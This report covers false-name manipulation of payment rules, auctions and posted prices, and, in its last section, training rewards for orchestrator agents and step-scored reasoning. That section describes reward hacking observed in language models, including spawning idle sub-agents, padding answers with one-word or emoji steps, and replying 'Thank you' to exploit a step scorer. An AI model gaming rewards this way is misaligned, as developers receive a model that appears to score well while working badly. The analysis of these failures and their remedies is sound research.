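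Copying can also distort payments. Suppose Ana's change is worth 4 units, and Ben submits a change worth 2 units together with a renamed copy of hers. The final score is 6. If the verifiers remove Ana's change, the score stays at 6 because the copy does the same job. If they remove Ben's submission, it falls to 4, and if they remove both, it falls to 0. The measured interaction is therefore 6 − 6 − 4 + 0 = −4, which looks like a conflict, and Ana has to pay Ben half of it. At $100 per unit, she ends up with $200 for work worth $400, while Ben gets $400 for work worth $200.

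The version that ignores conflicts would leave them with the correct $400 and $200 in this case. But if Ben's change had really depended on Ana's, the copy would have hidden that dependence too, and he would have owed her nothing. The royalty is therefore useful only where the sponsor can reliably detect copies. Zanolini and Le do not solve the problem of paying for earlier work that nobody can remove.

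### Paying an orchestrator that subcontracts

A finder's fee for each sub-agent has the same weakness as the balloon scheme, and it lacks the purchase price that protects some of the sellers Emek and colleagues study. An orchestrator can start its own sub-agent for almost nothing and report it as an outside specialist. If the buyer can't tell the difference, the orchestrator profits whenever the fee is higher than the cost of the deception.

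Suppose an orchestrator can do a whole job itself at a cost of $600, or do half at a cost of $300 and pay an outside specialist $200 for the rest. The buyer can offer $800 plus $100 per sub-agent, or a fixed price of $900 for the job. The table shows the orchestrator's profit.

| What the orchestrator does | Profit with finder's fees | Buyer pays | Profit with fixed price | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
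| Does everything and reports no sub-agents | $200 | $800 | $300 | $900 |
| Hires the specialist | $400 | $900 | $400 | $900 |
| Does everything and invents five sub-agents | $700 | $1,300 | $300 | $900 |
| Hires the specialist and invents four more | $800 | $1,300 | $400 | $900 |

Under the fixed price, the orchestrator earns nothing by inventing sub-agents, because their number does not affect the payment. It still has a reason to hire the specialist, which saves it $100. It delegates only when hiring someone else saves more than the handover costs.

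Other forms of finder's fee don't solve the problem. If the buyer caps paid sub-agents at five, every orchestrator can report five and add $500 to the price. If the buyer adds 10% to whatever the orchestrator pays its sub-agents, an orchestrator can pay $900 to its own sub-agent and collect another $90. A fee is safer when the buyer can verify something the orchestrator couldn't supply itself, such as a review by a licensed professional.

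Under the fixed price, the orchestrator loses money if a sub-agent fails, so it may demand a higher price. It also profits from hiring cheap, careless sub-agents unless the buyer checks the finished work. Sub-agents with other owners depend on the orchestrator to pay them, so they need an agreement with it before they start. The buyer has to define the whole job in advance, because an orchestrator that can divide it into separately priced jobs may once again gain by splitting.

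Fixed prices are least suitable when finding the right person is most of the work, as it was with the balloons. Emek and colleagues describe an earlier model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which everyone who passes on a request chooses what reward to offer the next person. An operator then gains nothing by adding a false name, because whatever one account keeps from the other stays with the same operator. But each real person in the chain wants to keep some of the reward. If a buyer offers $4,000 for a balloon and everyone passes on half of what they were offered, the fifth person would get only $250 for finding it, compared with $2,000 under MIT's scheme.

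## Running auctions in which bidders may use several names

A fixed price for a whole job is hard to game, but the buyer has to guess what the job costs. An auction avoids the guess because competing suppliers' bids show what they would accept. Auctions also work in reverse, when a seller offers something agents want, such as computing time.

Auctions are hardest to protect when the value of one item depends on getting others. An agent may need both a processor and memory, or a job may be worthless until every part is finished. For such cases, a *combinatorial auction* lets participants bid on bundles as well as single items.

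### The VCG auction

The standard design is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, developed between 1961 and 1973. It picks the allocation with the highest total declared value and charges each winner the amount by which its presence reduces the total declared value that the other bidders receive. With a single item, this charge is the second-highest bid. If each bidder uses only one name, bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do, and the outcome is efficient.

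Suppose a rival bids $100 for items A and B together and wants neither alone. An operator also needs both but values the pair at only $80, so it loses if it bids honestly. Instead, it bids $80 for A under one name and $80 for B under another, and both names win because their bids total $160. Without the first name, the rival would win, and the outcome would be worth $100 to everyone else. With the first name present, everyone else gets $80, which is the second name's bid. The first name therefore pays the $20 difference, and so does the second. The operator pays $40 for a pair it values at $80, and the rival, who values the pair more, gets nothing. If each name had bid $100, the operator would have paid nothing.

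Operators can also use false names to pay less for something they would have won anyway. If the operator values each item at $60 and the pair at $120, it wins under one name and pays $100. If it instead bids $60 for one item under each of two names, it pays $40 twice, or $80. The payment for each name is lower because the other name's bid counts toward beating the rival.

When a buyer uses VCG to purchase work, each winning supplier is paid the cost of the cheapest way to do the job without it, minus the cost of the other winners' parts. Suppose the cheapest way to do a job costs $4 and the next best costs $10. If one supplier does the whole job for $4, it is paid $10. If it poses as two suppliers, each doing a necessary part that costs $2, it is paid $10 − $2 = $8 under each name, or $16 in total. With k equal parts it is paid $6k + $4, which is $64 for ten parts.

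Suyama and Yokoo, in *Strategy/False-name Proof Protocols for Combinatorial Multi-Attribute Procurement Auction*, give a more extreme example with 100 tasks. One company can do them all for 100 and another for 110. The cheaper company gets 110 if it bids under its own name. If it poses as 100 companies that each do one task at a cost of 1, each gets 11 and the buyer pays 1,100. The cheapest supplier still does all the work, so the outcome is efficient and the only harm is the higher price.

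### Why no auction for bundles has every property

A better pricing formula can't fully solve this problem. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for bundles can be false-name-proof, efficient and individually rational at the same time. They compared three auctions, each with a rival who bids $100 for A and B together.

- Dana values A at $80 and Eli values B at $80. An efficient auction gives each of them their item. Dana would also have won with a value of $21, because $21 + $80 is more than $100, and individual rationality would then have limited her price to $21. She therefore can't pay more than $21 when her value is $80, or she would bid $21 instead. The same limit applies to Eli.
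- One operator values each item at $80 and the pair at $160. An efficient auction gives it both. It could have posed as Dana and Eli, so a false-name-proof auction can't charge it more than $42.
- One operator values each item at $30 and the pair at $60. An efficient auction gives both items to the rival. But if the operator claims to value each item at $80 and the pair at $160, it gets both for at most $42 and gains at least $18.

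Honest bidding is therefore not the operator's best strategy in the last auction, which contradicts the assumption that the rule was false-name-proof. Since nobody will join an auction that may leave them worse off, the designer usually has to give up either efficiency or protection against false names.

### When VCG is safe

The impossibility covers auctions that must handle every possible set of values. For some kinds of values, VCG resists false names without any change.

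An operator that splits one bid between two names saves the amount the second name adds to the highest attainable total when the first name is present, minus the amount it adds when the first is absent. In the example with values of $60, the second name adds nothing against the rival alone, because $60 doesn't beat $100. With the first name present, it raises the total from $100 to $120. The difference is $20, which is what the operator saved. Synergy between accounts made splitting profitable in the same way under the Shapley value.

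Yokoo and colleagues prove that VCG is false-name-proof if a group of bidders never adds more to the total value when more other bidders are present. This condition holds if the items are *gross substitutes* for every bidder, which means that raising the price of some items never makes a bidder drop another item whose price has not changed. With two items, the condition holds if nobody values the pair at more than the sum of its parts. With identical units, it holds if each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. An auction of interchangeable hours of computing time could meet the condition, but an auction of processors and the memory they need would not.

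Under these conditions, splitting can even increase a bidder's total payment, because each name also pays for what it takes from the other. This is why the operator paid more with two accounts in the auction for places in a model's queue.

With more than two items, each bidder's own values must show diminishing returns, and the condition must also hold for the bids as submitted. Otherwise, one bidder's false bid can make splitting profitable for another. An auctioneer can enforce the condition on bids by accepting only those that treat the items as substitutes. But a bidder who needs two items together then cannot express that, and may pay for one that is useless without the other. Economists call this the exposure problem.

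### What false-name-proof auctions have in common

Every strategyproof auction can be written as a set of price lists. Each bidder faces a price for every bundle, the auctioneer computes those prices only from other bidders' bids, and the bidder gets the bundle it likes best at those prices. The hard part is setting the prices so that two bidders never choose the same item. In *Characterization of Strategy/False-Name Proof Combinatorial Auction Protocols*, Yokoo shows that an auction is false-name-proof exactly when its price lists meet some additional conditions.

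The central requirement is that a bidder must never pay more for a bundle under one name than for its parts under several. VCG violates this in the first example, where the pair costs $100 under one name and $40 under two. Checking the requirement takes some care, because the auctioneer treats the bidder's other names as separate bidders when computing each name's prices.

The simplest auction that meets the requirement sells everything as one bundle to the highest bidder for the second-highest bid. In the first example, the rival gets both items and pays $80. Bids for A or B alone don't count, so the operator can't split its bid between names, and an extra bid for the bundle can only raise the price. But when Dana and Eli want one item each, the rival's $100 bid beats either of their $80 bids, although selling the items separately would create $160 of value.

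A bundle is minimal for a bidder if removing any item would lower its value to that bidder. The *minimal-bundle rule* gives the highest bidder only a minimal bundle and offers the remaining items to others. The price of a bundle is the highest bid by anyone else for a minimal bundle that shares an item with it.

Suppose one bidder offers $100 for A and B, another offers $60 for C, and a third offers $50 for B and C. The first bidder gets A and B for $50, and the second gets C for $50. The total value is $160, compared with $100 if all three items were sold as one bundle. The first bidder gains nothing by splitting into two names, because A would cost $0 and B $50, the same total. In the earlier two-item example, each of the operator's names would face a price of $100, because the rival's bundle overlaps with both A and B.

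The third construction uses reserve prices, which are minimum prices fixed before the auction, to decide whether to sell items together or separately. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol against False-name Bids*, call it the *leveled division set* protocol. With two items and a reserve of $50 on each, it works as follows:

1. If at least two bidders value the pair at $100 or more, the auctioneer sells it as a bundle for the second-highest bid.
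2. If nobody does, the auctioneer sells A and B separately, each for at least $50.
3. If exactly one bidder does, that bidder chooses between buying the pair for $100 and buying what it would have won in the separate sale. Nobody else gets anything.

The table adapts their examples. Dana has no use for B alone, Eli has no use for A alone, and a third bidder offers $60 for A.

| Dana's values | Eli's values | Result |
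|---|---|---|
| A $80, pair $110 | B $80, pair $105 | Dana buys the pair for $105 |
| A $80, pair $80 | B $80, pair $80 | Dana buys A for $60, Eli buys B for $50 |
| A $80, pair $110 | B $80, pair $80 | Dana buys A for $60, nobody gets B |

The auction leaves B unsold in the last row, even though Eli would pay $50 for it, because selling it to him there would give him a reason to lie in the first row. He would claim that the pair was worth only $80 to him and get B for $50 instead of nothing.

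An operator that wins A and B separately under two names pays at least $50 for each. It could have bought the pair for exactly $100 by bidding that amount under one name, so the extra name saves nothing. With three items, the auctioneer first tries to sell all three together, then pairs, and then single items. More generally, any bundle that an operator could assemble from separate purchases must have been offered at an earlier level for the sum of its items' reserve prices.

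Yokoo and colleagues simulated auctions with two items and ten bidders. When half the bidders needed both items and half wanted either one, selling the items as a single bundle achieved an average value of 1.66, or 93% of the attainable 1.79. When 70% wanted either one, it achieved 1.50 of 1.78, or 84%. Leveled division sets did better than the single bundle in both settings when the reserve prices were well chosen, but badly chosen reserve prices can leave the items unsold.

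### The price in efficiency

Averages depend on who turns up. Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues (2010), in *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms*, asked instead what share of the attainable value an auction can guarantee for any set of bidders. They proved that a false-name-proof auction of m different items can guarantee at most

2/(m + 1).

The proof assumes that the auction doesn't use chance and that the names of bidders and items don't affect prices. It also assumes that if a bidder with a high enough value wins every item, they still win every item after the auctioneer adds one that only they want.

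Suppose two items, A and B, are for sale. One bidder offers $100 for the pair, and Dana offers $99 for A. Under the assumptions, the bidder for the pair must win. If only A were for sale, a $100 bid would have to beat a $99 bid, and adding B, which Dana doesn't want, doesn't change the result.

Now Eli joins and offers $49 for B. Selling the items separately would create $148 of value. Suppose Eli won. He would pay at most $49, even if he had bid $99. By symmetry, if Dana bid $99 for A and Eli bid $99 for B, each would pay at most $49. Dana could have created that situation in the first auction by bidding $99 for B under a second name. She would have got both items for at most $98, which is less than A alone is worth to her. So Eli can't win. Dana can't win alone either, since she could then have won the first auction by entering Eli's bid herself. The bidder for the pair wins again, and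 the auction creates $100 of value out of a possible $148.

Each additional item can come with another bidder who offers $49, and none of these bidders can win, for the same reason. As the differences between the bids shrink, the attainable value approaches $50 × (m + 1), while the auction achieves only $100.

| Items | Guaranteed by selling one bundle | Upper limit for false-name-proof auctions |
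|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 50 | 2% | 4% |

The more sophisticated auctions don't necessarily guarantee more than the single bundle. The minimal-bundle rule guarantees the same share, 1/m, if every bidder wants just one particular bundle, but otherwise it guarantees nothing. Suppose one bidder values A at $100, B at $2 and the pair at $100, and another offers $99 for A. The first bidder would gain $1 by buying A for $99 and $2 by getting B for nothing, so it takes B. The second bidder would have to pay $100 for A and declines, so A stays unsold. The auction produces $2 of value out of an attainable $101. Leveled division sets also guarantee nothing, because a lone bidder who offers $49 against a reserve of $50 wins nothing.

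Iwasaki and colleagues designed an auction that reaches the upper limit when each bidder wants only one particular bundle. In effect, it sets the reserve prices from the other bids. It sells everything together if the best bid for the whole set is at least as high as every bid for a single item and at least twice the second-best item's bid. Suppose the bids are $100 for the pair, $80 for A and $60 for B. Twice $60 is more than $100, so the items sell separately for $50 each. If the bid for B is $40 instead, the bidder who offered $100 gets the pair and pays $80.

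An operator who values the pair at $80 could beat the rival's $100 by bidding $80 on each item under two names, but it would pay $50 for each item and lose $20. However, the auction never has more than two winners, so with ten items it may leave eight unsold. For bidders with more complicated preferences, the best guarantee that Iwasaki and colleagues found among existing auctions was still 1/m, the same as selling everything as a single bundle.

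### How badly VCG fails in practice

Auctions that are safe against false names have low efficiency guarantees, so VCG, which is unsafe, may not be worse. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta (2014) argue in *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions* that an auctioneer who cares about efficiency should often keep VCG and tolerate some false names.

Their result depends on how strongly the items complement each other. Let α be a limit on how much a bidder's other items can multiply the value that one more item adds. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta prove that VCG then achieves at least

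1/(1 + α)

of the attainable value in any equilibrium, meaning any situation in which no bidder could do better by changing only its own bids. This is at least half when values show diminishing returns (α = 1) and at least a quarter when α is 3, however many items are for sale. For ten items, the guarantee beats the limit for false-name-proof auctions whenever α is below 4.5.

The guarantee holds with any number of operators using false names if none of them submits bids that could lead to a loss and their bids stay within the limit α. It holds without these restrictions if only one operator uses false names and everyone else is honest. It does not cover auctions that never settle into an equilibrium.

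In their example, a telecom company values either of two licences at $1 billion and both at $8 billion, so the second licence adds seven times as much as the first. A competitor values one licence at $4 billion and has no use for a second. If both bid honestly, the first company wins both licences and pays $4 billion. If the competitor instead bids $8 billion for each licence under two names, it wins both and pays $1 billion for each. The auction then produces half of the attainable value, well above the guaranteed one eighth. But the seller's income also falls by half, from $4 billion to $2 billion, and the theorem puts no limit on that loss.

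The theorem gives no guarantee for jobs with necessary parts, because a part that is worthless alone but valuable in combination makes α infinite.

False names are also risky for the operator, because it doesn't know who else will bid. In the first example, suppose a third bidder offers $70 for A. The operator still wins both items under its two names, but it now pays $70 for A and $20 for the other item, a total of $90 for a pair it values at $80.

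Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2019), in *VCG Under False-name Attacks*, worked out when the risk of a higher bill is enough to keep bidders honest. They study two identical items and bidders who want either one item or both. Suppose an operator wants both, values them at $50 each, and can split its bid by using a separate name for each item. If its only rival offers $80 for both, splitting reduces the operator's bill from $80 to $60. If the rival instead offers $40 for one item, splitting raises the bill from $40 to $80, because each name pays for displacing the same bid. In this example, splitting saves money on average only if the chance that the rival wants a single item is less than one in three.

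Gafni and colleagues prove that with two bidders, honest bidding is an equilibrium whenever each bidder has at least a two-thirds chance of wanting one item, whatever the distribution of values. With three or more bidders, no threshold works for every distribution. If values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, a one-half chance is enough to deter a straightforward split. Gafni and colleagues checked every other kind of false-name bid for up to nine bidders and found the same threshold.

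More competition can make false names safer to use. Suppose an operator wants one of two items and values it at $100, while a rival offers $120 for both. The operator loses under one name. If it adds a second name that bids $50 for the other item, it wins both and pays $70 + $20 = $90. But if the rival turns out to want only one item, the second name makes the operator pay $50 for an item it would have got free under one name. If, in that case, another rival offers $120 for both items, the operator pays $60 with or without the second name.

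Gafni and Tennenholtz (2022) show in *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* that VCG is fully efficient, even when false names are free, if all bidders are very cautious and bids come in small fixed steps. These bidders compare two possible bids only in situations where the results differ, and prefer the one with the better worst case. They avoid claiming more than a bundle is worth, which risks a loss, or less, which risks missing a good purchase.

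This kind of caution is plausible for someone who bids once for an expensive licence, but much less so for an operator whose agents bid in thousands of small auctions, because it can accept occasional losses as long as it profits on average. The operator can also learn from earlier rounds what its rivals tend to bid, which removes much of the uncertainty that protects VCG in these results.

### Buying work with necessary parts

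Markets where AI agents sell work are likely to run into the worst case for VCG, because many jobs need every part done. An orchestrator may also split its bid without meaning to manipulate the auction. If it lets each sub-agent bid for its own part of the $4 job, the buyer pays $16 instead of $10. Two independent specialists who each did one part for $2 would submit the same bids and also get $8 each, so the buyer can't use the bids to tell the two cases apart.

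VCG is a poor way to buy such jobs even when nobody uses false names. Suppose a finished job is worth $12 to the buyer and needs two specialists who can't be replaced, each willing to do their part for $2. Each specialist gets the value of the job minus the other's cost, $12 − $2 = $10, so the buyer pays $20 for something worth $12. Suyama and Yokoo prove that any strategyproof auction that always chooses the efficient outcome will sometimes leave the buyer or a supplier worse off.

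They also give a false-name-proof rule for buying several tasks whose values add up. For any bundle of tasks, the rule offers a supplier the buyer's value for the bundle minus the largest surplus from any competing bid that covers at least one of the same tasks. Suppose a buyer values a set of tests and its documentation at $100 each. An operator can do each for $60, and a rival offers to do both for $150. The rival's surplus would be $50, so the operator gets $200 − $50 = $150 under one name. If it splits into two names, each is offered only $100 − $50 = $50, which is less than the $60 cost. Under VCG, the same split would have raised the operator's pay from $150 to $180.

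The rule fails when the buyer needs every part. It has to assign each task a separate value, and these values can't add up to more than the finished tasks are worth. If each task is worth nothing on its own, every separate value must be zero, and the rule buys nothing. The team-hiring mechanism described earlier can buy such jobs, but its guarantee covers only sellers who own one part each.

A simpler solution is to invite bids only for the complete job and pay the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid. This is the procurement version of selling everything as one bundle. The supplier with a cost of $4 gets $10 however many sub-agents it runs, because no one can bid on a part. If it also bids for the whole job under another name, it can lower its payment but not raise it. But the rule doesn't protect suppliers from the buyer, who could enter a fake bid of $5 and halve the supplier's pay.

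Independent specialists then have to find each other before the auction. Suppose two of them could do the job together for $4, while two generalists would charge $10 and $12. If the specialists don't form a team, the cheaper generalist wins the job and is paid $12. An orchestrator can prevent this by hiring the specialists for $3 each and bidding $6, and it would be paid $10.

### Posted prices

The buyer can also publish a fixed price for the job instead of using bids to set it, and give the job to the first qualified supplier who accepts. An operator can't change that price, so extra names don't raise its pay. If the buyer publishes prices for several tasks, the price of a bundle should be the sum of the separate prices, as under a flat rate. The buyer also has to define the tasks itself, as it does when it pays an orchestrator a fixed price.

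The buyer pays for this safety by having to estimate the right price. For the job that costs one supplier $4 and the next best $10:

- At $3, nobody accepts.
- At $8, only the cheaper supplier accepts, and the buyer pays less than the $10 it would pay in an honest VCG auction.
- At $12, both would accept. If the more expensive supplier answers first, the work costs $6 more than necessary.

A buyer who knows little about costs can offer a low price and raise it until a supplier accepts. Suppliers then have a reason to wait, but an operator gains nothing by waiting under several names, because the first acceptance ends the sale. The buyer should raise the price for the whole job rather than for each part. Otherwise, the supplier of the last part can hold out for almost the full value of the job once the buyer has bought all the others.

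When a buyer offers a fixed price, the method for choosing among the suppliers who accept matters as much as the price. Yokoo and colleagues point out that picking a winner at random is not false-name-proof, because each extra name is another chance to win. Taking the first acceptance avoids this problem but favours fast agents, so a lottery may seem fairer. A buyer with enough work for everyone who accepts doesn't have to choose among them.

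Prices that adjust automatically can bring the problem back. If a platform raises its price when few accounts accept, an operator with many accounts can hold most of them back until the price rises. To avoid this, the platform can base its prices on information current participants can't influence, such as the cost of similar jobs completed elsewhere.

Sellers of computing time or other resources can also post prices or hold a separate second-price auction for each item. Gafni and Tennenholtz note that separate auctions are false-name-proof. They also cite research showing that these auctions achieve a good share of the attainable value if bidders know how each other's values are distributed and no bundle is worth more than the sum of its parts. Separate sales bring back the exposure problem for an agent that needs a processor and memory together, so the seller should offer the two as a single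 item.

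## Setting training rewards for agents that divide their own work

In the markets described so far, someone has to notice that a payment rule rewards splitting and decide to exploit it. A training reward can produce splitting without either step. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and a training algorithm makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. If attempts that split a job into pieces happen to score higher, the agent learns to split jobs.

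False names are less of a problem in training, because the developer runs all the agents and knows which sub-agents belong to which orchestrator. But rewards, unlike payments, aren't limited by a budget. An agent can keep raising its reward for as long as it can divide the work into more pieces, and the developer ends up with a model that has learned to work badly. However, the developer can change the reward partway through training, while a buyer usually can't change a payment rule after announcing it.

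### Rewarding an orchestrator for delegating

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in early 2026, is a language model that can act as an orchestrator. According to Kimi's announcement, it can run up to 100 sub-agents on one task. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives the reward for training the orchestrator:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf.

Here r_perf scores the result of the whole task, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, and r_finish rewards it for the share of sub-agents that complete their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ scale the two bonuses.

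Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and left the sub-agents as fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. Some sub-agents may do their part badly even when the final answer is right, or well even when it is wrong. Training them together would have required a way to divide the credit, such as the Shapley value.

The bonus for starting sub-agents addresses a failure that Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. An orchestrator that is new to delegating probably gets worse results with sub-agents than alone, so the training algorithm makes it delegate less, and it never gets enough practice to improve.

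But a bonus for starting sub-agents can cause the opposite failure, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and each sub-agent started adds 0.05. An orchestrator that solves the task alone earns 1, while one that starts 30 idle sub-agents and gets the answer wrong earns 1.5. The finishing bonus is meant to prevent this. It depends on the share of sub-agents that finish their work, and idle sub-agents lower that share.

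An orchestrator can still collect the finishing bonus by assigning trivial subtasks. If it tells 30 sub-agents to reply with a single word, all of them finish. It can also raise the share of sub-agents that finish by splitting easy subtasks. Suppose three sub-agents finish easy subtasks and a fourth doesn't finish a hard one, so the share is 75%. If the orchestrator splits the three easy subtasks into nine, nine of ten sub-agents finish and the share rises to 90%, although the hard subtask is still unfinished.

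Moonshot deals with this by reducing both weights to zero during training. The bonuses give the orchestrator early practice at delegating, and once they are gone, trivial subtasks earn nothing. If the bonuses end too soon, the orchestrator may go back to working alone, and if they last too long, it has time to learn how to exploit them. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of 84 works, Zhang (2026) notes that Moonshot has not disclosed its schedule, and found no principled method for choosing one.

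A small bonus can have as much effect on training as a large one. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, train an orchestrator called ParaManager with a common algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. The algorithm subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If eight attempts all fail but four of them earn a bonus of 0.01 for starting sub-agents, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.005, so those four attempts get +1 and the others get −1. A bonus of 1 would give the same values. With this algorithm, lowering a bonus reduces its influence only when the attempts' rewards also differ for other reasons.

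Yuan and colleagues cap their bonus instead of removing it. ParaManager earns 0.5 if its average number of simultaneous calls per round reaches a threshold, and another 0.5 if it uses enough different tools. Further calls earn nothing, and they reduce a separate efficiency reward once the total cost of calls exceeds a budget. The cap prevents large gains from launching 30 idle sub-agents, but an orchestrator just below the threshold can still gain by adding a pointless call. The bonuses are also large, together worth as much as a right answer. A right answer, perfect formatting and full efficiency earn 1 each, so a wrong answer that meets both thresholds can score 3 out of 4, the same as the maximum for a right answer that meets neither.

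### Counting only the slowest sub-agent

Moonshot also changed how it measures the length of a job. Normally a developer limits the total number of steps an agent may take. Moonshot limits the *critical steps*, which count only the slowest sub-agent in each stage of the work:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (the orchestrator's steps + the steps of the slowest sub-agent).

The table applies this to a job that takes 24 steps. The orchestrator needs one step to start a group of sub-agents.

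| Who does the work | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator alone | 24 | 24 |
| Two sub-agents with 12 steps each | 25 | 13 |
| Three sub-agents with 8 steps each | 25 | 9 |
| Three sub-agents with 20, 2 and 2 steps | 25 | 21 |
| Three with 8 steps each, and ten that do one pointless step | 35 | 9 |

If the limit is 15 critical steps, the orchestrator can't finish the job alone or by dividing it unevenly. It has to divide the work well to earn the reward for a right answer, so it has a reason to delegate even after the bonuses end. Moonshot wrote training tasks that were hard to finish within the limit without delegating. The limit has no effect on a short task that one agent can finish in time.

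In the last row, the ten extra sub-agents don't shorten the job, so they earn nothing, but the measure doesn't penalize the orchestrator for them either. An orchestrator that learned to start useless sub-agents while the bonuses were high therefore has little reason to stop. A developer who cares about computing costs needs a limit on total work as well, like the budget for ParaManager. The measure also counts steps rather than time, so an agent could probably lower its count by merging two searches into one step.

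Moonshot's own results suggest that much of the delegation was useful. On broad web searches, Kimi K2.5 with sub-agents was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its accuracy score rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an outside comparison in which ten models orchestrated sub-agents from the same pool, was less favourable. Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Kimi K2.5's result is what one would expect if it had learned to start too many sub-agents, but the comparison can't show that the training reward was the cause. The test also forced every orchestrator to delegate all the work, which is not how Moonshot trained its model.

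### Other counts that agents can inflate

Zhang's survey describes similar problems with other rewards for teams of agents:

| What the reward counts | How agents can raise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents started | Start some that do no useful work | Reward finishing, count critical steps |
| The team's joint result | Do little and receive the same reward as the others | Estimate each agent's contribution |
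| Messages that a judge approves | Write longer messages | Reward the outcome of the discussion |
| Successful tool calls | Make redundant calls | Make the reward depend on the task's result |

Researchers have reported all of these failures but directly measured only some, so the survey is better evidence that they happen than of how often they happen.

Rewarding tool calls only when the agent completes the task still leaves an incentive to make redundant calls. If each successful call earns 0.1 under this rule, an agent that completes the task earns 3 for making 30 such calls but only 0.5 for making five. To remove the incentive, the reward must also stop growing with the number of calls.

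It is harder to reward only the sub-agents that a task needed. When an orchestrator starts a sub-agent and the task succeeds, the record doesn't show whether the orchestrator would have succeeded without it. Zhang concludes that no reward based only on what happened can settle this, because the answer depends on an attempt that nobody made. The developer could rerun the task without the sub-agent, but doing this for dozens of sub-agents takes a lot of compute.

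### Rewarding each step of reasoning

A single agent can also gain reward by adding steps to its solution. Rewarding only the final answer gives the training algorithm little information about which steps in a long solution were good. Some developers therefore use a *process reward model*, a second model that scores each step.

Adding up these scores creates the same problem as a fixed bonus per step in a contest. If every acceptable step earns 0.2, a solution with five steps earns 1. Cutting each step in two doubles the reward to 2 for the same reasoning. The agent writes the text, so it also decides where the steps begin and end. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention of treating a blank line as the boundary between steps, which lets an agent create a new step just by adding a blank line.

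In experiments, a model exploited step rewards more crudely, by adding worthless steps rather than splitting good ones. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with a reward for right answers plus a score for each step. In one example, the model began with a sensible plan whose steps scored above 0.9, then wrote steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. Those steps scored only 0.1 or 0.2 each, but the scores added up, and the total reached 146.42. Since no step can score more than 1, the solution must have had well over a hundred steps.

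Penalising length didn't reliably help. With a fixed penalty per step, every useless step that scores more than the penalty still increases the total reward. When Gao, Xu and colleagues padded correct solutions with repeated steps, the padded versions could still rank higher under this kind of penalty.

They then tried two other remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns nothing and a step that scores 0.2 loses 0.7, so no step can add to the total. *Delta* subtracts the next step's score from each step's own score. The last step earns nothing from Delta, because the reward for a right answer already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score.

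Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. Under Delta they earn 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the first step's score. The rewards from the second step onwards add up to 0.8, the second step's score. The training algorithm evaluates each step by the rewards from that point on, so a good step still does better than a bad one, but further steps don't raise the total.

The table shows the share of problems in the MATH benchmark that the model solved.

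| Training reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Right answers | 30.6% |
| Right answers and step scores | 11.2% |
| Right answers and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Right answers and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Right answers and step scores with both | 31.4% |

The 11.2% figure comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because the model got even worse later. The two remedies removed the harm, but together they improved on rewarding right answers alone by less than one percentage point. For this model, a developer who could check the answers would have lost very little by leaving out step scores.

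### Using the lowest score instead of the sum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an answer the score of its worst step. If the steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the answer gets 0.3. Splitting the first step in two doesn't change that score, and adding steps can lower it but not raise it.

They compared this with adding up the scores, using a larger mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With the sum, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. The scoring model had given higher scores to steps that discussed how to approach a problem than to steps that tried to solve it, so the agent learned to discuss problems without solving them.

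When the reward was the lowest step score, the model improved for much longer, but at around update 270 its scores rose sharply while its answers got worse. It had learned to cheat in a different way, by replying with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scoring model reads from left to right, so it scored these replies without information about whether a solution would follow. A rule that never rewards extra steps can therefore still reward leaving out the difficult ones. The same failure occurred in every experiment that relied on step scores alone.

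One version of the method also rewarded merging steps. It compared each step with the average score per step in other answers to the same problem, which penalised answers with more steps, so the model learned to write its whole answer as one very long step.

Even the resistance to padding is only approximate, because Cheng and colleagues replace the exact minimum with a weighted average that gives low scores much more weight. A step with score r has a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), with T set to 0.1. If one step scores 0.2 and four others score 0.9, the answer gets 0.203, which is close to the minimum. With a thousand steps at 0.9 it would get 0.53, so an agent that can add enough good steps could still hide a bad one. A smaller T would make this harder.

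Checking some of the final answers helped more. Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and rewarded the model for matching them, which prevented the collapse into empty replies. With these rewards and step scores, the model averaged 53.3 on the benchmarks, compared with 48.3 when they supplied answers for every problem and used no step scores. But a single benchmark accounted for 4.5 points of the five-point difference, so the evidence that step scores add much is weak.

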